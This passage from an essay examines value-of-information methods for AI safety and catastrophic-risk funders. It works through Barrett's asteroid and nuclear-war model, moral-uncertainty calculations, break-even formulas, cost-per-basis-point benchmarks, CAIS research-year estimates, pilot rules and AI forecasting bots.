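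$$\frac{\Delta_b}{c_b} = \frac{\Delta_a}{c_a + w}$$

Solving for *w* and averaging over everything uncertain gives Barrett's version of the EVPI:

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \mathbb{E}\left[c_b\,\frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_b} - c_a\right]$$

The first term is what the better result would have cost at the old option's rate, and the second is its actual cost. For the $10 million funder choosing between options A and B, the formula gives 10 × 140/100 − 10, or $4 million, the same as the standard method.

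### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett applies the formula to three risks. The first is a collision with one of the large, visible asteroids that astronomers have not yet found, which happens about once in two million years in the model. The second is a collision with a dark comet, which telescopes may not detect until it is heading for Earth. Barrett uses a range of zero to about one dark comet collision in 75,000 years, before a further adjustment for uncertainty. The third is nuclear war, with a yearly probability between zero and 1 in 1,000 and a most likely value of 1 in 10,000.

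Barrett considers two remedies. A programme to track and deflect asteroids would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion, and would help only against visible asteroids. A year's food for seven billion people, at 70 cents a day each, would cost about $1.8 trillion and would help people survive all three. Barrett assumes that each remedy removes between 10% and 90% of any risk it affects, with every value in that range equally likely.

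| | Asteroid tracking | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Fall in yearly risk per $1 billion, with nuclear war in scope | 40 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
| Fall in yearly risk per $1 billion, without nuclear war | 40 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
| Chance of being the more cost-effective, with nuclear war in scope | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of being the more cost-effective, without nuclear war | 0.999 | 0.001 |

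Barrett uses 10,000 simulated draws to estimate the value of perfect information at $2 billion if nuclear war is included and $400 million if it is not. Barrett takes this as evidence that research on catastrophic risks can be very valuable, and that analysts learn more by studying several risks together.

### Testing the two figures

The $400 million is surprising. Without nuclear war, the decision-maker would choose asteroid tracking, and perfect information would change that choice in only about ten of the 10,000 draws.

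In a draw where the stockpile is 20% more cost-effective than tracking, it costs 240 times as much and removes 288 times as much risk. The formula multiplies tracking's $7.5 billion cost by 288 and subtracts the stockpile's $1.8 trillion cost, which gives a gain of $360 billion. Gains of roughly this size in 0.1% of draws average out to about $400 million across all draws.

That $360 billion is the saving compared with buying the same protection through 288 asteroid programmes. But 288 programmes could not provide that much protection, because the first would already deal with most of the asteroids such a programme can handle. The formula does not account for this limit on room for more funding.

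The answer is very different if the budget is fixed. Suppose the decision-maker has $7.5 billion and could buy part of a stockpile at the same rate as a whole one. A 0.1% chance of moving that money would be worth $7.5 million if the move gained as much as the tracking programme was expected to achieve. With Barrett's ranges, the move can gain at most about a quarter of that, so perfect information is worth no more than $2 million or $3 million. A decision-maker who could afford both remedies could buy both, and the research would then change only the order in which they were bought.

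The formula has a second problem, which also affects the $2 billion figure. Its derivation replaces a ratio of averages with an average of ratios. Barrett justifies this by treating every step as linear, but division is not linear, so the two values can differ greatly.

For example, suppose a $10 million grant is equally likely to yield 190 units or 10, for an average of 100, and the alternative yields 40 for certain. With perfect information, the funder would switch to the alternative in the bad case and gain 30 units. The bad case happens half the time, so the EVPI is 15 units, or $1.5 million at the grant's expected rate of ten units per million dollars. Barrett's formula gives $30 million in the bad case because it converts the 30 units to dollars at the grant's rate in that case, one unit per million. Averaged over both cases, this gives an EVPI of $15 million, which is more than the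 grant.

When nuclear war is included, the stockpile is the option that sometimes does badly. If we value every gain at the stockpile's expected rate and assume the decision-maker has $7.5 billion to spend, the $2 billion figure falls to a few hundred million dollars. This is still roughly a hundred times the corrected figure without nuclear war, so Barrett's point about studying risks together holds up much better than the dollar amounts.

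Barrett also suggests that research expected to leave the choice unchanged can still have value if it is cheap and removes enough uncertainty. This conflicts with the standard analysis, in which research that could never change the choice has no value.

### What Barrett's model leaves out

AI is on Barrett's list of global catastrophic risks but does not appear in the example. Adding it could change the ranking, as adding nuclear war did. This would require estimates of the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, the cost of a remedy, and the share of the risk that the remedy would remove. Barrett could take the cost of asteroid tracking from a US National Research Council report, and deflecting an asteroid clearly reduces the risk of an impact. Estimating that an alignment research programme would remove 10% to 90% of the risk from AI would be a guess about what the funder wants to find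 out.

Even for asteroids, the EVPI covers only the quantities that Barrett treated as uncertain. Barrett fixed the stockpile's cost at $1.8 trillion, although he points out that the food would keep most of its value if people ate it before it expired and replaced it. If the net cost fell below about $110 billion, or 6% of the purchase price, the stockpile would beat asteroid tracking even without nuclear war. Research on storing and reselling grain could therefore be worth more than research on comets, but the model can't measure this because it holds the stockpile's cost fixed.

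Barrett acknowledges several difficulties in going further. One catastrophe can make another more likely, and nobody could model all these interactions. People disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe, and the threshold can change which remedy looks best. The model also ignores timing and budgets. Above all, there is no single rich decision-maker whose main aim is to reduce these risks cost-effectively. Governments, foundations and companies each control part of the response and have other goals. Barrett suggests starting with a broad, rough model of every major risk and using value-of-information calculations to decide which parts to improve first.

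Barrett co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) with Seth Baum, and the institute has since become more cautious about the method. In *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Baum writes that analysts can formally work out which analyses are worth doing, but that this "adds an extra layer of complexity" and the choice comes down to judgement in the end. He recommends starting with a small analysis and continuing only if it proves useful. In *Risk & Decision Analysis*, the institute now says it is willing to put numbers on a risk only when it has a sufficiently rigorous basis for them.

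Baum's other worry is that nobody will use the results. Decision-makers often commission risk analyses to help with a choice. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2019) explains that analysts of global catastrophes usually start from their own concern about the subject instead, so no decision-maker has asked for the analysis. Baum admits to having spent too much time on analysis and too little with decision-makers, partly because much of GCRI's funding was strictly for research. An AI safety funder that commissions its own study has an advantage because it is both the audience and the decision-maker.

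### Paying to learn what matters

A funder can be as unsure about its values as about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the standard value-of-information calculation to "moral information", meaning any argument or experience that ought to change someone's basic moral beliefs.

In their example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give. A malaria charity would produce one QALY for every $100, or 100,000 QALYs. A campaign against battery cages would let 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year for every $100. The head is 99% sure that improving the hens' lives has no moral value, but sees a 1% chance that each hen's improved year is worth a hundredth of a QALY. If so, the campaign would produce the equivalent of 3.8 million QALYs. Its expected value is 38,000 QALYs, so the foundation chooses the malaria charity.

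There is a 1% chance that perfect moral information would reverse that choice, which would gain 3.7 million QALYs. The expected gain is therefore 37,000 QALYs, which would cost $3.7 million to buy through the malaria charity. If the foundation had to fund the research from its $10 million, it should be willing to spend up to 27% of that budget.

No study of ethics is perfect, so the value of consulting the philosophical literature depends on how often the foundation believes it reaches the right answer. Consulting it is worth $2.3 million at 90% reliability and about $300,000 at 75%. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even a finding that the hens matter would raise the chance that they do from 1% to only 2.3%, and the campaign becomes the better grant only at about 2.6%.

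The value also depends on the starting 1%, which MacAskill and colleagues made up, though they think it could once have been a simplified version of the views of Open Philanthropy's leaders. Perfect information is worth $370,000 if the starting figure is 0.1%, and about $9.6 million, nearly as much as the whole grant, if it is 2.6%. The calculation shows that moral information can be very valuable, but a funder would need a firm view of its own chance of being wrong about ethics before it could set a research budget this way.

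MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a funder can make the guess less arbitrary by looking back at how often earlier study changed its moral views and how much better its later decisions seemed as a result. They add that philanthropists almost never pay for moral evidence. GiveWell's survey in Kenya and Ghana is a rare exception.

The same calculation could help a funder choose between AI safety and global health, because that choice depends partly on how much future generations count. It would help less in choosing between two AI safety grants that reduce the same risk, since placing a higher value on future lives raises the value of both grants by the same proportion.

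### Research that adds a new option

In the calculations so far, the funder chooses from a fixed list. In 2022 the psychologist Falk Lieder and two colleagues modelled research that adds a new intervention to the list. Suppose a funder has a budget of *m* dollars, and a project costing *c* has a probability *p* of producing an intervention *n* times as good as the best existing one. The project is worth funding if

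$$p\,(n-1) > \frac{c}{m-c}$$

The left side is the expected improvement in whatever the funder buys next, and the right side is the cost of the research as a share of the remaining money. For a funder with $1 billion and a $1 million project, a 1% chance of a 10% improvement is just about enough to justify the project.

Lieder and colleagues then let the quality of the new intervention vary continuously. The funder adopts it only if it beats the best existing one, so a poor result loses only the research spending, and greater uncertainty about quality raises the expected gain. Suppose new interventions are on average 10% worse than the best existing one. If their quality has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the option to adopt a good one still improves the funder's expected results by about 1%. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the improvement is about 4%.

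In simulations by Lieder and colleagues, research usually did better than spending everything on existing interventions. If new interventions matched the best existing one on average and had a standard deviation of 5%, each dollar of research did 3.3 times as much good as a dollar spent on existing interventions. If the standard deviation was only 1%, research did 0.7 times as much good and wasn't worth funding. It did 0.8 times as much good when new interventions were on average half as good as the best existing one and had a standard deviation of 25 points. Lieder and colleagues conclude that well-chosen research could be at least two to five times as cost-effective as existing interventions.

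These results depend on how much money a new intervention can absorb. The model's main range is $1 million to $1 billion, with a midpoint of about $32 million. In the case where research did 3.3 times as much good, the expected improvement is 2%. A 2% improvement on $32 million is worth about $630,000, which is less than the $790,000 midpoint of the model's range of research costs. Research does more good on average because a few new interventions can use hundreds of millions of dollars. A new AI safety programme that could use only $10 million would gain $200,000 from the same improvement.

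The model also assumes that the funder can tell whether the new intervention is better. When a commenter raised this, Lieder suggested adding the cost of finding out to the cost of the research. For a new way to encourage vaccination, that might be the cost of another trial, but it is unclear what trial would show whether a new alignment technique is better.

### When the size of the grant can change

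Research is also worth more to a funder that can adjust how much it gives. Let *v* be the funder's current estimate of the good that a dollar would do, and *V* its estimate after a closer look. The two are equal on average, but *V* has a standard deviation of *s*. If the funder gives in proportion to its estimate, the total good is proportional to the estimate times the amount given, or *V*², and

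$$\mathbb{E}[V^2] = v^2 + s^2$$

The funder would expect *v*² without the closer look, so the value of the information is *s*², the variance of the later estimate.

Suppose one cause currently scores 10, and investigation would show that its true score is 8 or 12, with equal chance. Another scores 8, and investigation would show that its true score is 1 or 15, also with equal chance. The expected totals are 104 for the first and 113 for the second, so the funder should investigate the second, even though it looks worse today. Information accounts for 49 of the second cause's 113 points and only 4 of the first's 104. If the funder would give each cause a fixed sum whatever it learned, the information would add nothing to either total.

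This is a useful correction to the habit of investigating only the causes that already look best. But the formula is wrong when a grant might do harm. If *V* is equally likely to be 5 or −5, the formula gives 25 as the value of the information, because squaring −5 produces a positive number. The funder can only decline the harmful grant, so the actual value is 12.5. This error matters most for AI policy grants, whose effects could be good or bad.

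The parameter *s* is also easy to misread because it measures how far the investigation would move the estimate, which can be much less than the funder's uncertainty. If six months of analysis would leave a funder just as unsure about AI regulation as before, *s* is close to zero.

### Calculations for AI safety grants

Nobody appears to have published a value-of-information calculation for an actual AI safety grant. The closest attempts concern broader decisions. They include Cook's estimate of what better AI timelines would add to a spending schedule and Bates's claim that knowing how dangerous AI is could be worth trillions. The Rethink Priorities model estimates the value of research that redirects a funder's money, but its worked example is not about AI.

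In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, GCRI analysts Barrett and Baum (2017) include value of information among the methods that could be applied to AI far more capable than people. At least one funder, the Future of Life Institute, has also paid for research on the underlying question. Its $119,670 grant for Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, was to study which projects would do most to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI (*Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*).

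A table in EA Crux Project's *Expected Value of AI Safety Research* puts the value of learning how difficult alignment is at $1 billion to $10 billion, and the value of learning the probability of catastrophe at $10 billion to $100 billion. The table doesn't specify a budget, the options for spending it, or a current choice that the information could improve. Even $10 billion is more than five times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, so the second estimate would make sense only if governments or AI companies also acted on the answer.

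Companies deciding which AI systems to try out are in a better position to use the method. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives a procedure for calculating the EVSI of a pilot with a stated number of cases and a three-year horizon. Under this procedure, a pilot whose EVSI is below its cost should not be funded unless someone states a separate reason. A "shadow run" shows the system's errors but not the value it would add, so its EVSI for estimating that value is zero. Many AI safety grants resemble a shadow run because the funder can't observe the change in risk.

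## What can AI safety funders calculate without a full model?

A funder that can't estimate how a grant changes the risk of catastrophe can still work out how often a study would have to change its mind to be worth the price. Let *C* be the study's cost, *M* the money that would move if the study changed the allocation, *g* the proportional gain in cost-effectiveness on that money, and *q* the chance that the study changes the allocation. The study is worth its cost if

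$$q\,M\,g > C$$

Suppose a $500,000 study could change how a funder allocates $100 million of grants, and the change would make that money 10% more effective. The change would be worth $10 million, so the study would break even if it had a 5% chance of causing it. This calculation doesn't use a probability of catastrophe. GiveWell's estimate for its $2 million study has the same form, except that GiveWell starts with a probability that the study will change its grants. An AI safety funder can instead calculate the break-even probability and judge whether it is plausible.

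| Money that would move | Chance needed for a 5% gain | Chance needed for a 10% gain | Chance needed for a 50% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| $50 million | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| $100 million | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Funders can easily overestimate *M*, which excludes money they have already promised and grants they would make whatever the study found. The estimated gain also has to allow for mistakes. If three changes in four gain 10% and the fourth loses 10%, the average gain is 5%, and the $100 million study needs a 10% chance of changing the funder's grants instead of 5%.

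### The gain needs a unit

A funder has to measure two grants on the same scale to say that one is 10% better than the other. This is manageable if both grants train the same kind of researcher. If one pays for a technical laboratory and the other for policy fellowships, the funder has to estimate how each affects the chance of catastrophe. Funders disagree about those effects, so a switch that one considers a 10% gain may be a loss by another's estimate.

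The problem is smaller when a study might show that a programme does nothing, because zero is the same in every unit. The funder could then move the whole sum to its next-best grant. For a $20 million programme, a $500,000 evaluation needs only a 2.5% chance of showing that the programme does nothing to break even. The evaluation wouldn't have to measure risk. It could find, for example, that every graduate of a fellowship has left the field, in which case the fellowship probably isn't reducing risk through their work.

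Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, recommends looking for cases like this, where a simple check makes the decision clear. A funder can check whether the organisation is doing anything, whether it is absurdly expensive for what it does, and whether it is plainly worse than another project the funder could support. Such checks can catch the worst grants, but they don't help to rank the rest.

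### Shortcuts from health economics

Health economists have quick methods for funders who can't wait for a full model. The shoulder calculation by Glynn and colleagues is one of them, and a free web tool does the arithmetic. In an appendix, they estimate that avoiding one point of shoulder pain and disability is worth 0.00471 QALYs, which converts the trial's £21 per point into about £4,500 per QALY, well below NICE's threshold.

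The trial would be worth more if the choice were closer. The pilot study put the new rehabilitation programme 5.5 points ahead. If any improvement were enough to justify the programme, better evidence could avoid a loss of up to 87,727 points. If costs or side effects meant that the programme had to be at least 6 points better, that figure would rise to 249,555. If it had to be at least 10 points better, the figure would fall to 112,250.

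Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tried a slightly fuller method on nine proposals to SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials. Their model for each proposal had at most three states: alive before the event the trial measures, alive after it, and dead. The screening committee scored each proposal before and after seeing the estimates. These ranged from a loss of $2.1 billion to a gain of about $16.5 billion.

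The committee changed its score for eight of the nine proposals, but it didn't switch any recommendation between approval and rejection. The proposal with the highest estimated value started with the worst score and kept it. The exercise was therefore worth nothing for those nine decisions by the standard of value-of-information analysis. The ranking did change, which could matter to a committee that can fund only some of the trials it approves.

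*Concomitant health benefits package design and research prioritisation* describes a method that needs even less work. It uses the sensitivity analyses in published cost-effectiveness studies to estimate the most that research could achieve. In Malawi, it identified three interventions that might do more harm than good as part of the national health package, given what else the money could buy. Research on them could avert an estimated 122,000 DALYs.

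All three methods save time by reusing other people's measurements or models. An AI safety funder has no equivalent of the pain questionnaire and few cost-effectiveness studies to reuse, but it can still use the list of inputs. Glynn and colleagues describe a "narrative" version, in which a committee discusses what makes research valuable without calculating anything. For every research application, a funder could ask who would use the result, how soon it would arrive, how long it would stay useful and how much money it could redirect.

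### Asking people to compare grants

When nobody has measured an outcome, a funder can ask informed people how much better one grant is than another. Sempere tried this with six researchers and nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. Participants compared the grants in pairs and estimated each one's value relative to a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They then made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again.

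Answers like these can be used as *g* in the break-even formula. If people think grant B would do three times as much good as grant A for the same money, moving the money from A to B gains 200%. But in many cases, the same person's ranges for the same grant didn't overlap between the two methods. The participants' ranges mostly agreed after the discussion, partly because some were so wide. On a scale where all nine grants were supposed to total about 100, one person's range for a grant to AI governance researchers at Oxford ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere also thought that social pressure might explain some of the agreement.

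Such rough judgements can't show whether a change would gain 10%, but they might reveal a tenfold difference. Many of the participants did think a single grant accounted for most of the total value.

The exercise took roughly three to five hours of people's time per grant. At $100 an hour, five hours cost $500. For a $500,000 grant, that is worth paying if the exercise has a 1% chance of moving the money to something 10% better.

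One reader suggested asking evaluators, before a grant is made, to predict the range their own estimate will fall in afterwards. This is close to what a value-of-information calculation needs. If the whole range is above the funder's bar, the evaluators don't expect the results to change the decision.

### A price for a basis point

A funder could also compare each grant with a fixed price for reducing existential risk. Sempere proposes three such prices per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of risk.

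Sempere calculates the most demanding price by dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk (an estimated $3 billion to $15 billion) by the total risk (an estimated 7% to 30%), which gives an average of about $5.4 million per basis point. At that price, the available money would be just enough to remove all of the risk, so Sempere would eagerly fund anything cheaper. For the most lenient price, Sempere imagines 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 100% to zero. That costs about $3 billion per basis point, and Sempere would reject anything more expensive.

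Technical AI safety research provides a benchmark between the two. Sempere guesses that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, divides the cost of its work by that reduction, and gets $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. That range is too wide to make many real decisions clear.

The benchmark also depends heavily on the type of average. The median cost is about $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, because the simulation includes some cases in which research achieves almost nothing. A donor with a fixed sum should instead average the risk reduction per dollar. On that measure, $1 million buys 0.136 basis points, which is about $7.4 million per basis point.

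Unlike the break-even calculation, the demanding price depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the community has $9 billion and the total risk is only 0.12%, the median sceptic's forecast for AI, the price rises to $750 million per basis point. Under this method a sceptic should pay about 140 times as much, because the method assumes that the money can go only to existential risk.

Sempere warns against confusing what a basis point is worth with the lowest price someone can buy it for. Sempere values a good pair of headphones at $6,000 or more, but wouldn't pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. Earlier suggestions for what to pay per basis point range from $100 million to more than $70 billion, partly because people were answering different questions.

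With figures this far apart, large errors are hard to notice. Sempere's list includes an illustration from a Rethink Priorities model in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion lowers risk by 0.6%. The list gives this as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the correct range is $133 million to $333 million, about 80 times higher.

### Research years and viewer-minutes

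A proxy unit counts something that a grant visibly produces. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and trains people for the field, commissioned estimates in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. A participant's total over a 60-year career is

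$$Q = s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,y(t)\,k(t)\,d(t)\,dt$$

Here *s* is the weight for the person's job (10 for a professor, 1 for a research scientist and 0.1 for a PhD student), and *a* is their ability. The functions inside the integral represent time spent on research, the topic's relevance to safety, productivity, the chance of staying in AI, and a discount for later work. A programme's benefit is the participants' totals with the programme minus their totals without it.

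| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize contest on detecting hidden behaviour in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

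The first row implies that attending one social event produces about half a research year per person, which surprised one reader who checked the code. The figure is based on the assumption, drawn from practitioners' beliefs, that the event slightly changes what people work on afterwards. CAIS's analysts say that switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold.

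The discount rate also strongly affects whether programmes for students look better than programmes for professionals. In the model, research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today, so one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time. For someone who expects better AI models to make later research 20% more valuable each year, a research year now is worth less than three months of work in eight years' time. The unit also excludes the work of politicians and lobbyists, so funders can't use it to compare research with policy.

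A proxy can still help funders find a testable assumption. A study could compare the later papers of people who went to the event with those of similar researchers who didn't. But ten such events would cost only $52,000, so showing that they were worthless could save at most that much. The study would be worth more if its findings also applied to workshops and prizes.

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch (2025) use a similar unit for videos. They multiply the minutes people watch by ratings for the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches the funder's values. They then divide by cost. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

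One creator, whose short videos scored 18, redid the calculation with different viewing and cost figures and got 389. Abramovitch defended the original cost because it included weeks of unpaid work. Counting that work accounts for a factor of three of the difference. The rating for the message runs from −1 to 1, so funders who disagree about whether to pause AI development could disagree about whether a video does good or harm. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* proposes additional criteria, but a funder would need to weigh those too.

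### Pilots with a written rule

A pilot grant can produce the missing evidence if the funder decides beforehand what result would change the next grant. Medical researchers sometimes plan trials this way. *The use of early decision modelling and value of information analysis* (Hall, Smith and colleagues, 2015) tested an approach that uses a trial's preliminary data to decide whether to continue and how to design the next stage.

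Suppose a funder is considering $2 million for a programme that trains safety researchers, and could first spend $100,000 on a pilot with ten trainees. It thinks the programme is equally likely to be good or poor. Each trainee would have a 50% chance of working in the field a year later if the programme is good, and a 20% chance if it is poor. The funder's next-best grant does as much good per dollar as this programme would if 40% of trainees were working in the field a year later. The funder expects 35%, so without a pilot it turns the programme down.

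The funder writes down that it will pay the $2 million if at least four of the ten trainees stay. A good programme has an 83% chance of passing and a poor one 12%. Funding a good programme gains the equivalent of $500,000 given to the next-best grant, while funding a poor one loses the equivalent of $1 million. The pilot's information is therefore worth about $147,000. Since the pilot is also expected to do $87,500 worth of good, its net cost is $12,500.

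The written rule matters because the funder may be tempted to be lenient. If it lowers the pass mark from four trainees to three, a poor programme's chance of passing rises to 32%, and the information is worth only about $75,000. If it pays the $2 million regardless of the result, it loses $250,000 on average.

The number who stay is still a proxy, and some trainees would have entered the field anyway. Sempere suggests comparing applicants just above a fellowship's admission line with those just below it, which would help separate the programme's effect from the applicants' own ambition. This comparison would need more than ten people. The funder also has to wait a year, which is a serious drawback if timelines are short.

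### Can AI forecasters do the work?

Whether a pilot will pass its test is a short-term question, and AI can now forecast many of those about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, although the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024.

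Using bots to make the forecasts costs little. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, found that the makers of the most successful bots spent about $1.40 per question. The *Conditional Trees* study interviewed 24 people for about an hour each before its forecasters could start on 75 questions. At $1.40 a forecast, ten bots could estimate the chance of each of the 75 events, the chance of extinction if it happens, and the chance of extinction if it doesn't, for about $3,150 in total. The funder would have to choose good bots, because Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

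These results don't show that the bots' conditional forecasts about extinction would be any good. The spring tournament's questions resolved within about five months, and a typical one, according to Metaculus, was how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and the large human lead it cites has since almost disappeared, but its point still holds. There is also no market price for the effect of an AI safety grant, and *The copier line* reports that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market prices they were shown.

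Nobody will ever observe how much one grant lowered the chance of catastrophe, so nobody can check a forecasting bot's estimate of it. People who distrust experts' estimates of AI risk have little reason to accept a bot's. Bot forecasts also can't give a funder better options, a unit of value that its staff agree on, or the freedom to move money. If several funders use the same bots, they may all make the same mistake.

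AI forecasts could still help with parts of the calculation that people can check. A funder could ask bots how likely a study is to finish on time, how many trainees will stay in the field, or what its own evaluators will think of a grant a year from now. The answers would help the funder estimate *q*, the chance that a study changes the allocation.

### The case for judgment

Many grantmakers rely on expert judgment instead, with good reason. A formal estimate can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. Taken literally, CAIS's table implies putting as much money as possible into conference parties, which CAIS's analysts don't recommend. They warn that explicit models leave out interactions between programmes and what people learn by running them. Some cancer researchers complained to Carlson and colleagues that the estimates were unfair to trials of expensive drugs. Sempere, who wrote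 the work on thresholds several years before publishing it, now doubts that such work is worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave.

*Value of Information: A Tool to Improve Research Prioritization and Reduce Waste* (Minelli and Baio, 2015) argues the opposite for medicine, saying that setting research priorities by expert consensus tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. That worry seems at least as relevant to AI safety, a small field where grantmakers and applicants often know each other.

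An explicit estimate is also easier to correct than a grantmaker's intuition, because other people can redo the calculation. Anyone can divide $8 billion by 60 and find the error in Sempere's list, and the video creator could challenge a score of 18 because Chen and Abramovitch had published their inputs.

The cancer study can't settle the argument, because Carlson and colleagues measured whether the committee's scores changed, not whether it chose better trials. But grantmakers can use calculation for some decisions and judgment for others. If someone asks for $500,000 to study a question that could redirect only $5 million, a grantmaker can quickly calculate that the study must make that money more than 10% more effective to justify its cost, even if it is certain to change the decision. For a choice between a policy fellowship and a technical laboratory, the available estimates are so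 rough that an experienced grantmaker's judgment may do just as well. The grantmaker should still write down what they expect the money to achieve, so that someone can later check their judgment.
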